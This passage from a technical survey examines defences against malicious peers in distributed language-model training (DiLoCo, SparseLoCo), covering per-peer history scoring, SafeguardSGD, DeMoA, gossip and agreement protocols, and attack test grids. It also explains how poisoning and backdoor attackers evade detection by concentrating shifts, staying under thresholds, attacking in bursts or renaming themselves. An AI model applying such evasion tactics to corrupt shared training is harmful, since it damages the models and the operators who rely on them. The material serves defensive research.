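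Longer rounds seem to protect this attacker, but they also make its shift less harmful. If the honest spread comes from noise, a shift with the same z is 22 times smaller relative to honest progress at H = 500 than at H = 1.

An attack on many parameters at once is easier to detect. If the attacker shifts a single parameter by 0.16 standard deviations, the score takes 625 rounds to reach 4. If the attacker makes the same shift in every parameter and the noise spreads over 10,000 directions, comparing pairs of rounds reveals the attack in about three rounds. A patient attacker would therefore concentrate the shift in a few directions.

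### Why a rule needs memory

Medians, trimmed means and Krum use only the current round's values, so they can't distinguish some attacks from honest variation. Suppose 20 peers send values for one parameter, and in some round four of them send 5 and the rest send 0. If the four are attackers who always send 5, the right answer is 0. If all 20 peers are honest and each sends 5 in a random fifth of its rounds, the right answer is 1. A rule that uses only this round's values gives the same output in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

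Tracking the values each peer sends across rounds can reveal attackers. If the same four peers send 5 for ten rounds in a row, they are almost certainly attackers, because any one honest peer has about a one in 10 million chance of doing that.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves a general version of this. If shuffling the peers' names within each round doesn't change a method's result, there is a bowl-shaped loss on which that method's final error stays above a level proportional to (b/n) · σ², however long training runs. DiLoCo's outer momentum does not help, because it accumulates only the combined updates and doesn't track who sent what.

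The theorem applies after t rounds only if the number of attackers, b, is at least 4 · (1 + ln t). With nine attackers among 20 peers, this condition holds for only three rounds. It would take 24 attackers for the theorem to cover a run of 128 rounds, and 39 to cover one of 5,500. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a memoryless rule must fail in a run with 20 peers, although experiments with even smaller groups show that such a rule can fail.

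The paper's remedy is worker momentum, but attackers can also use history, as Özfatura and colleagues showed with their attack on centered clipping.

### Keeping a record for each peer

Alistarh and colleagues gave an early method for detecting malicious drift. Their server keeps a running average of each machine's gradients and removes any machine whose average strays too far from the others. The allowed distance shrinks like one over the square root of the number of exchanges. Removing a machine does not require restarting training.

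That method was designed for convex losses. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a simple attack that either made it expel most honest workers or ruined the training of a neural network. They proposed SafeguardSGD as a replacement.

1. For each worker, the server adds up the gradients received since the start of a short window and of a long one.
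2. In each window, it picks as a reference any worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of all the sums.
3. It removes every worker whose sum lies more than twice the threshold from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers.

The distance between an honest worker's sum and the reference grows roughly as √t over t exchanges, while a constant bias makes it grow as t. A test of this on CIFAR-10 used ten workers, four of them malicious. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy.

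| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 22.4% |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 20.0% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 74.5% |

The last row shows an attack that stays under the threshold. SafeguardSGD detected none of these workers and lost over two percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same attack reduced accuracy to 60%, compared with about 68% under the hidden shift. SafeguardSGD also missed workers that flipped labels or sent outdated gradients, but those did no measurable damage.

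The workers exchanged gradients at every step, and the theory behind the threshold does not carry over well to a few long rounds. In units of the largest deviation an honest worker can have in one exchange, the proof sets the threshold at

8 · √(T · ln(16nT/p))

for a window of T exchanges, where p controls the chance of failure. For 20 peers, 128 rounds and p = 1%, this is about 353, so the server removes a peer at a distance of 706. But two sums can be at most 256 apart after 128 rounds, so the test could never remove anyone. It would need at least 1,100 rounds, or 550,000 steps at H = 500. In their experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set the thresholds from a trial run on an honest worker, and an operator of a DiLoCo run would have to do the same.

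### When the assumptions fail

An honest peer whose data always differs from the group's, such as one that trains only on legal texts, deviates in the same direction every round, just as an attacker would. With the values from the earlier model of noise and drift (noise of 10 and a data offset of 0.5), an honest peer's score reaches 4 after 6,400 steps at any H if the offset lies along the tested direction. The score keeps rising after that, so a longer record strengthens the false evidence against the peer.

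Rotating the data can separate the two causes, because an offset moves with the data while a bias stays with the peer. If every peer gets a new share of the data each round, the offsets become another source of noise. They still act in one direction for a whole round, so the score for the run falls to

√N · δ / √(σ² + Hζ²)

where ζ² is the average squared offset. With the same values, the denominator is 10.0 at H = 1, 10.4 at H = 30 and 15 at H = 500. Detection at H = 500 therefore takes 2.25 times as many steps as with noise alone. Here rare exchange does help the attacker, unless peers also change their data within the round.

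**Drift within a round.** The simple formula counts all H steps equally. Because drift makes the effect of early steps fade or grow, some steps dominate the update, and the bias stands out less from the noise. If each step changes the effect of earlier ones by 1%, the score from a round of 500 steps falls from 22.4 · δ/σ to about 14 · δ/σ, and the operator needs about two and a half times as many steps. At H = 30 the loss is negligible. The loss occurs only when the attacker biases its inner steps, for example by training on poisoned data. If the attacker instead adds its shift directly to the finished update, the full shift appears there.

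**Attacks in only some rounds.** Suppose a peer shifts its update by one standard deviation in five consecutive rounds and behaves honestly otherwise. Its score is 2.2 over those five rounds but only 0.4 over 128. A short window is better at detecting such bursts and a long one at detecting weak, steady shifts, so it makes sense to keep both. The shortest possible burst is one round, which covers 500 steps when rounds are long, and only the tests applied within that round can stop it.

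A peer that returns under a new name has no record. An attacker with a hidden shift of z = 0.67 can use one name for up to 36 rounds before its average score reaches 4. It would need 60 names to cover 64,000 steps at H = 30, but only four at H = 500. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* notes that if the set of attackers can change every round, its lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. It suggests registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification.

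SafeguardSGD can tolerate some renaming by readmitting every worker at the start of each long window. With these resets, it kept its accuracy under the hidden shift in the experiments. The resets work if names change at the window boundaries, but not if an attacker can open a new account whenever its score gets high. An open run could give newcomers a small weight until they have a longer record, although that would also waste some of the honest newcomers' work.

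### Peers that miss rounds

Honest volunteers come and go, and in some rounds the attackers may outnumber those present. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, let the server keep a momentum vector for every client and use it when that client is absent. If a client takes part with probability p, its vector changes as follows:

- present: mᵢ ← (1 − αp) · mᵢ + α · gᵢ
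- absent: mᵢ ← (1 − αp) · mᵢ

Here gᵢ is the client's new gradient and α, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. The server applies a robust rule to all the vectors, old and new. Attackers who are a minority of all clients therefore remain a minority in every round. With p = 0.1 and α = 1, a vector loses 10% of its length in each missed round and has 35% left after ten.

The team trained image classifiers with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and on average a tenth or half of the clients took part in each round. Their method, DeMoA, had the highest accuracy in most settings. On CIFAR-10 with 10% participation, ordinary robust aggregation failed during the first pass over the data, when attackers first outnumbered honest clients in a round. DeMoA did poorly with some aggregation rules. With a typical constant for the aggregation rule and 10% participation, its formal guarantee holds only if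 less than 0.2% of clients are malicious, compared with 20% in the tests.

The clients took one gradient step per round. In DiLoCo at H = 500, a vector from ten rounds ago comes from a model that has since taken 5,000 inner steps, so it may no longer be a good stand-in. Storage is another problem, since one 72-billion-parameter vector for each of 70 peers takes 10 terabytes at two bytes per number. An expelled attacker's vector must also be deleted, or it will keep influencing the result. Otsuka and colleagues leave attacks designed to exploit the stored vectors to future work.

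### A procedure for a run with long rounds

The following procedure combines these ideas. No published experiment has tested it on DiLoCo. It assumes that the run rotates data among peers.

1. After each round, subtract the average of the other peers' updates from each peer's update, and divide by the median length of the round's updates. The result is the peer's deviation.
2. Calculate the cosine between this deviation and the sum of the peer's earlier deviations in the current window. Then add the new deviation to the sum.
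3. In a trial with trusted peers, measure the mean and standard deviation of these cosines. The mean may be slightly above zero because each peer keeps its own AdamW state between rounds.
4. During the open run, subtract the honest mean from each new cosine, divide by the honest standard deviation, and add the result to the peer's running score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds k · √W at any time in a window of W rounds. Start a new window every W rounds.

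If honest scores are independent and roughly normal, the chance of an alarm in one window is at most twice the chance that a normal value exceeds k. A 128-round run with 20 peers, H = 500 and W = 32 has 80 peer-windows.

| Alarm level k | Chance per peer-window | Expected false alarms, whole model | Expected false alarms, 80 layers checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.2 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.005 | 0.4 |
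| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

Windows of 16,000 steps give the same figures at H = 30 and H = 1, but the operator can trust them less as H grows. At H = 500, one trial window with 20 peers yields at most 640 cosines, which is enough to estimate their mean and standard deviation but not how often extreme values occur. A sum of 32 scores also less reliably follows a normal distribution than a sum of thousands, so the real number of false alarms could be higher.

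The operator should investigate an alarm before excluding the peer, because an honest peer with unusual data or a faulty processor can also trigger one. In the next round, the operator can give the peer zero weight, keep collecting its updates, and assign it data that another peer has already used. If the deviation continues on the new data, the peer itself is the likely cause. For stronger evidence, a trusted machine can recompute one of the peer's rounds, which takes H inner steps. If that confirms the suspicion, the operator excludes the peer and uses the saved updates to correct the model and the outer momentum.

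### Agreeing on whom to exclude without a server

Without a server to collect a single update from each peer, a malicious peer can send different updates to different peers. Its score could then pass the alarm level on some machines but not on others. If only half of the peers exclude it, the peers compute different averages and no longer start the next round from the same model.

Some methods let each peer protect itself without a common decision. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) proposes a method in which each peer moves its model towards its neighbours' models and limits the influence of the most distant ones. How many attackers this tolerates depends on how well the honest peers remain connected. If all 20 peers exchange updates with each other, no such method can tolerate a third or more malicious peers, so the limit is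 six. The guarantee for the paper's practical rule covers three. If the peers form a ring, even one attacker is too many. Errors can also build up when peers repeat the exchange to bring their models closer together.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) describes a method in which each node requests models from a few random peers. Attackers cannot push their models onto everyone because they have to wait for a request. Contacting only a few peers reduces traffic in networks of thousands of nodes. For 20 peers with 10% attackers and 128 rounds, the paper's formula for a 99% guarantee requires more than 400 requests per node, so nodes in a small group might as well contact everyone.

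Neither method produces a shared list of excluded peers. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by having small committees compute one approximate median for everybody. The peers run a full agreement protocol only once, at setup, to choose the random seed that assigns the committees. GISKARD tolerates just under a quarter of the peers being malicious, if messages arrive within a known time and every peer has a verified cryptographic key. It also hides individual updates to protect privacy, so nobody can keep a record of what each peer sent.

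A run that wants both a common model and individual records could instead agree on the evidence:

1. Each peer signs a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of its update and sends it to all the others before the deadline.
2. Peers forward the fingerprints they receive. Two different fingerprints with the same signature for the same round prove that the signer cheated.
3. The peers use an agreement protocol or a blockchain to settle which updates count in this round. An update counts only if enough peers confirm that they have received all of it, since an attacker could publish a fingerprint and withhold the update from half the group.
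4. Every peer calculates the scores from those updates, with the same rounding, and applies the same alarm level. Any exclusion takes effect in the next round.

The peers vote only on what arrived, so attackers cannot expel an honest peer simply by accusing it. Rounding matters because processors can give slightly different results, which could otherwise split the group when a score is close to the alarm level. Infrequent exchange makes this procedure practical. The peers run the agreement protocol once per round, on fingerprints of a few dozen bytes. A one-minute delay adds 5% to a 20-minute round at H = 30 but only 0.3% to a 5.6-hour round at H = 500.

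## Testing a configuration before a run

The defences described so far affect one another. Sparsification can make the median zero in almost every coordinate, and outer momentum keeps applying a peer's error after the operator has expelled that peer. The operator therefore has to test the whole configuration. An outside reviewer with the code and settings could run the same tests, because one cluster can simulate all the peers.

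### Honest runs first

The first runs contain no attacker.

1. Train with trusted peers at the planned settings, and train a second model the ordinary way on the same number of tokens. Measure the honest spread and how often peers send the same entries.
2. Switch on one defence at a time and count the extra tokens the model needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 11 billion instead of 10 billion, that defence adds 10% to the cost of training even if nobody ever attacks.
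3. Switch on all the defences together, since their costs may not simply add up.
4. Save complete checkpoints, as for a rollback, early, midway and late in training.

Attacked runs can start from these checkpoints, which saves compute and makes comparisons fairer. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) compares two ways of turning a combined momentum into a model update. Without an attack, models trained from scratch reached 88.6% accuracy with one method and 50.8% with the other, so the methods' results under attack were hard to compare. When both continued from the same checkpoint, the gap without an attack shrank to 0.6 percentage points.

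### A grid of attacks

The grid then varies five settings.

| Setting | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Inner steps per round, H | 30, 100, 500 |
| Malicious peers among 20 | 1, 4, 8 |
| Share of entries sent | 1.56%, 12.5%, all |
| Outer momentum | 0, 0.9 |
| Data | shared, split by topic |

These values give 108 combinations, or 2,160 runs with four attacks and five random seeds, which is feasible only for a small model. For a larger model, the operator can test the planned configuration and the eight that differ from it in only one setting, which takes 180 runs. A few more configurations should change H and the share of entries together, because the best share rises with H.

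Every attacked run needs an honest twin with the same checkpoint, seed and data order. Four measures compare the two.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Loss against tokens | Loss on held-out text, plotted against the tokens that honest peers have processed |
| Damage per malicious round | Extra loss compared with the honest twin at the same token count, divided by the number of malicious rounds |
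| Rounds to recovery | Rounds from the last malicious update until the extra loss is no larger than the usual difference between seeds |
| Honest updates rejected | Share of honest updates excluded or, for a median or trimmed mean, share of honest values discarded |

With outer momentum, most of the movement comes after the attack, so the operator should measure the damage again about 20 rounds later. Averages can also hide damage. In one test by Malinovsky and colleagues, an image classifier under attack averaged 74.0% accuracy but scored only 25.1% on its worst class. For a language model, the operator should measure loss separately for each language and subject.

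### Errors that make a defence look better

A weak attack can't show whether a defence works. Under mild attacks in the Muon study, a plain average taken after bucketing matched or beat a geometric median. The team then let the attacker try four candidate messages against the current geometric median before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with the average and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median, so the geometric median helped but was far from sufficient.

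If the inner learning rate is the same at every H, the results combine the benefit of averaging more batches with the harm from client drift. Scaling the rate as 1/H, as Allouah and colleagues did, limits the drift but may give a far lower rate than an operator would use. A fair test tunes the rate for each H in honest runs and also reports results at a fixed rate.

Comparing configurations after the same number of rounds favours large H, because a round at H = 500 covers about 17 times as many tokens as one at H = 30.

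Too few seeds can hide or exaggerate a difference. In the test with the adaptive attacker, the damage was 27 points lower with the geometric median than with the average. Six pairs of runs gave a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 34 points. With the same variation between pairs, three pairs would have given roughly 11 to 43 points.

Relying on small image models is the hardest problem to avoid, because most published tests use them. A larger model has more room to learn a backdoor alongside its main task, and language models train on different data with different optimizers. Small models are useful for ruling out bad configurations, but the final candidates need a test on a language model trained with AdamW.

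### How honest peers' settings change an attack

The training settings of honest peers can matter as much as the choice of defence. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, surveyed 15 papers on backdoor attacks and found that most chose these settings without clear justification. They then ran experiments that varied the settings. In the main one, they trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server drew ten clients per round and averaged their updates. After 1,000 honest rounds, the malicious clients attacked for 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000 to measure how long the backdoor lasted.

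The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced the highest backdoor success rate across the tested attacker settings. Each column covers one of the four attacks.

| Change by honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4 | 52 | 41 | 32 |
| Passes over local data from 2 to 20 | 13 | 62 | 35 | 27 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 4 | 24 | 67 | – |
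| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6 | 18 | 10 | 27 |

The missing figure is for an attack that made training collapse at some batch sizes. Higher momentum also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 25 points, while extra passes lowered it by less than 3 points for three of the four attacks.

Lachnit and Karame recommend that honest participants use a learning rate of 0.15, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, ten local passes and batches of 32. They tested these values against attackers that adjusted their own settings in response. Against A3FL, with no other defence, the backdoor's success rate during the attack fell by only 10 percentage points, but the number of rounds for which it kept working on more than half of the trigger images fell by 98.6%.

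The result suggests that longer rounds can help honest peers. With about 500 images per client, going from 2 to 20 passes raises H from about 16 to 156. However, part of the benefit comes from longer honest updates outweighing malicious ones, and a run that scales every update to the median length would lose that part. The study tested only image classifiers, without compression or outer momentum.

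Tokens are a better unit than rounds for comparing computation, because the amount of data processed in a round can vary. The paper's recommended settings reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, which it offers as evidence that they add little or no computation. But each round had ten local passes over the data instead of two, so the total rose from 494 passes to 1,640, or 3.3 times as much data processed.

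### What ByzFL provides

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library that already covers part of such a test. It includes the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Multi-Krum and centered clipping, along with nearest-neighbour mixing, bucketing and ARC. Its attacks include sign flipping, label flipping, inner-product manipulation and ALIE. The last two have adaptive versions that try a range of strengths each round and keep the one that moves the aggregation rule's output furthest from the honest average.

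One settings file defines the whole experiment. The published example has ten honest clients that take five local steps per round, and one to four attackers. Testing each number of attackers with three data splits, two aggregation rules, two attacks and three seeds takes 144 training runs. For each rule, the library reports the result under the most damaging attack, so that averaging across attacks doesn't hide a failure.

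ByzFL supports ordinary federated averaging and training with an exchange at every step. To test DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, a developer would have to add:

1. language-model training with AdamW, where each peer keeps its optimizer state between rounds;
2. an outer optimizer with its own learning rate and momentum, placed after the robust rule;
3. compression before the robust rule, with a separate error-feedback buffer for each peer;
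4. attacks that choose which entries to send, and that judge success by the loss several rounds later;
5. attacks that start and stop at chosen rounds, with token counts and full checkpoints;
6. a score based on the final loss.

The last change matters because ByzFL records the highest accuracy reached during training, so a model that learns well and then collapses would still get a good score. The rules and attacks also work outside the library's training loop, so a developer could call them from existing DiLoCo code instead.

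### A worked configuration

This example has 20 peers, four of them malicious, and H = 30. Each peer uses error feedback and sends 64 of every 4,096 entries. The system limits each block to the median length for its position, averages the messages and applies the result with η = 1 and no outer momentum. We also assume that the average cosine between uncompressed updates was 0.5 in an honest trial. The figures below are calculated from values in earlier sections, not measured in experiments.

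1. **Selection.** All 20 peers take part in every round, so there are never more than four attackers. If the system instead drew peers from a large pool with the same share of attackers, the sampling formula would require 67 per round.
2. **Honest spread.** Before compression, the 16 honest updates have a relative spread of 0.88. The lowest κ possible with four attackers is 0.33. The product is 0.29, so an ideal rule could guarantee the right direction. The trimmed mean's proven bound of 2.7 is too high to do so.
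3. **Compression.** If peers choose entries independently, the cosine between honest messages falls to about 0.016 and the relative spread rises to 12. The product is then 4, and no rule can guarantee the direction. A median or trimmed mean would also discard almost everything, which is why this system averages.
4. **Averaging.** The attackers send the same entries every round, while an honest peer sends each entry about once in 64 rounds. If all values are equally large, the attackers outweigh the honest peers at those entries by 4 / (16 × 1/64) = 16 to 1.
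5. **Scoring.** A validator that tests five random peers per round misses all four attackers in 28% of rounds. Testing all 20 before averaging would take 4.5 minutes of a 20-minute round.
6. **Outer step.** An error e moves the model by e once, with nothing left over for later rounds.

Averaging the compressed messages is the weakest step. The operator could improve it by comparing each peer's entries with those it sent earlier. An honest peer that has just sent an entry has little left to send there, so constant repetition looks suspicious. If the attackers had to send each entry as rarely as honest peers do, their advantage of 16 to 1 would become a disadvantage of 1 to 4. The operator would first have to measure how often honest peers repeat popular entries.

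Raising H to 500 changes the answer. Of the densities that Sarfi and colleagues list, 50% worked best at H = 250, so the middle column below assumes 50% for H = 500. Adding outer momentum of 0.9 to sparsified updates made the loss much worse in their tests, so that configuration would probably fail the first honest run. The last column therefore assumes uncompressed updates and DiLoCo's η of 0.7.

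| | H = 30, 1.56% sent, μ = 0 | H = 500, 50% sent, μ = 0 | H = 500, all sent, μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious weight at chosen entries (honest = 1) | 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total movement from an error e | e | e | 7e |
| Movement still to come after the first round | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Inner steps by all peers in one round | 600 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to score all peers, relative to training | 22.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

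With H = 500 and outer momentum, the main weakness is slow recovery from any error that gets through aggregation. The momentum buffer keeps applying the error for thousands of inner steps, and a record of each peer's updates may not reveal a small shift in a single parameter before the run ends. The operator should therefore score every peer before aggregation, which adds little time to such a long round, and save copies of the momentum buffer so that the run can be rolled back.

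### Combinations tested in print

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of DiLoCo's outer step under attack. The server uses a robust rule, usually Krum, to combine the workers' gradients, then applies the same Nesterov equations as DiLoCo. A small Transformer that classifies the sentiment of tweets reached 80.2% accuracy without an attack and 76.9% when 8 of 20 workers carried out a sign-flipping attack. The best competing methods stayed around 73%.

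Momentum therefore did not prevent learning under attack, although the theory allows much more damage. In Xu and colleagues' bound, μ = 0.9 multiplies the permanent error by up to 172 at the same step size, and by 17 if the step size is cut tenfold to compensate. They chose each method's settings by its test accuracy under sign flipping, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

The next table compares tests under attack with honest experiments and live runs. "None staged" means nobody attacked the run as part of a test.

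| Work | Local steps | Compression | Outer momentum | Attacks | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues (2024) | 5–35 | none | none | four, including ALIE | 2.4 million |
| Chen and colleagues | 49–98 | none | none reported | random noise | image classifier |
| Lachnit and Karame | 2–20 passes over local data | none | none | backdoors | image classifier |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1 | none | running average, 0.85 | four, including ALIE | small image classifier |
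| Xu and colleagues | 1, and 5 in a test on MNIST | none | 0.85–0.95 | four, including mimic | ResNet-18, 11 million |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | top 10% | none | four, including ALIE | logistic regression |
| Malinovsky and colleagues | 1 | none | none | up to five, one adaptive | 38 million, language |
| Sarfi and colleagues, controlled tests | 15–250 | top-k | with and without | none | 512 million, language |
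| Charles and colleagues | 30 | none | Nesterov | none | 10 billion, language |
| Lidin and colleagues, first run | 1 | DeMo | none | none staged | 1.2 billion, language |
| Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B | 30 | top 1.56% | none | none staged | 72 billion, language |

No test in the table combines many local steps, compression and a deliberate attack, with or without outer momentum. The largest language model trained under a deliberate attack is about 1,900 times smaller than Covenant-72B. A first test of this combination would not need a model as large as Covenant-72B, since the original DiLoCo experiments used a far smaller one.
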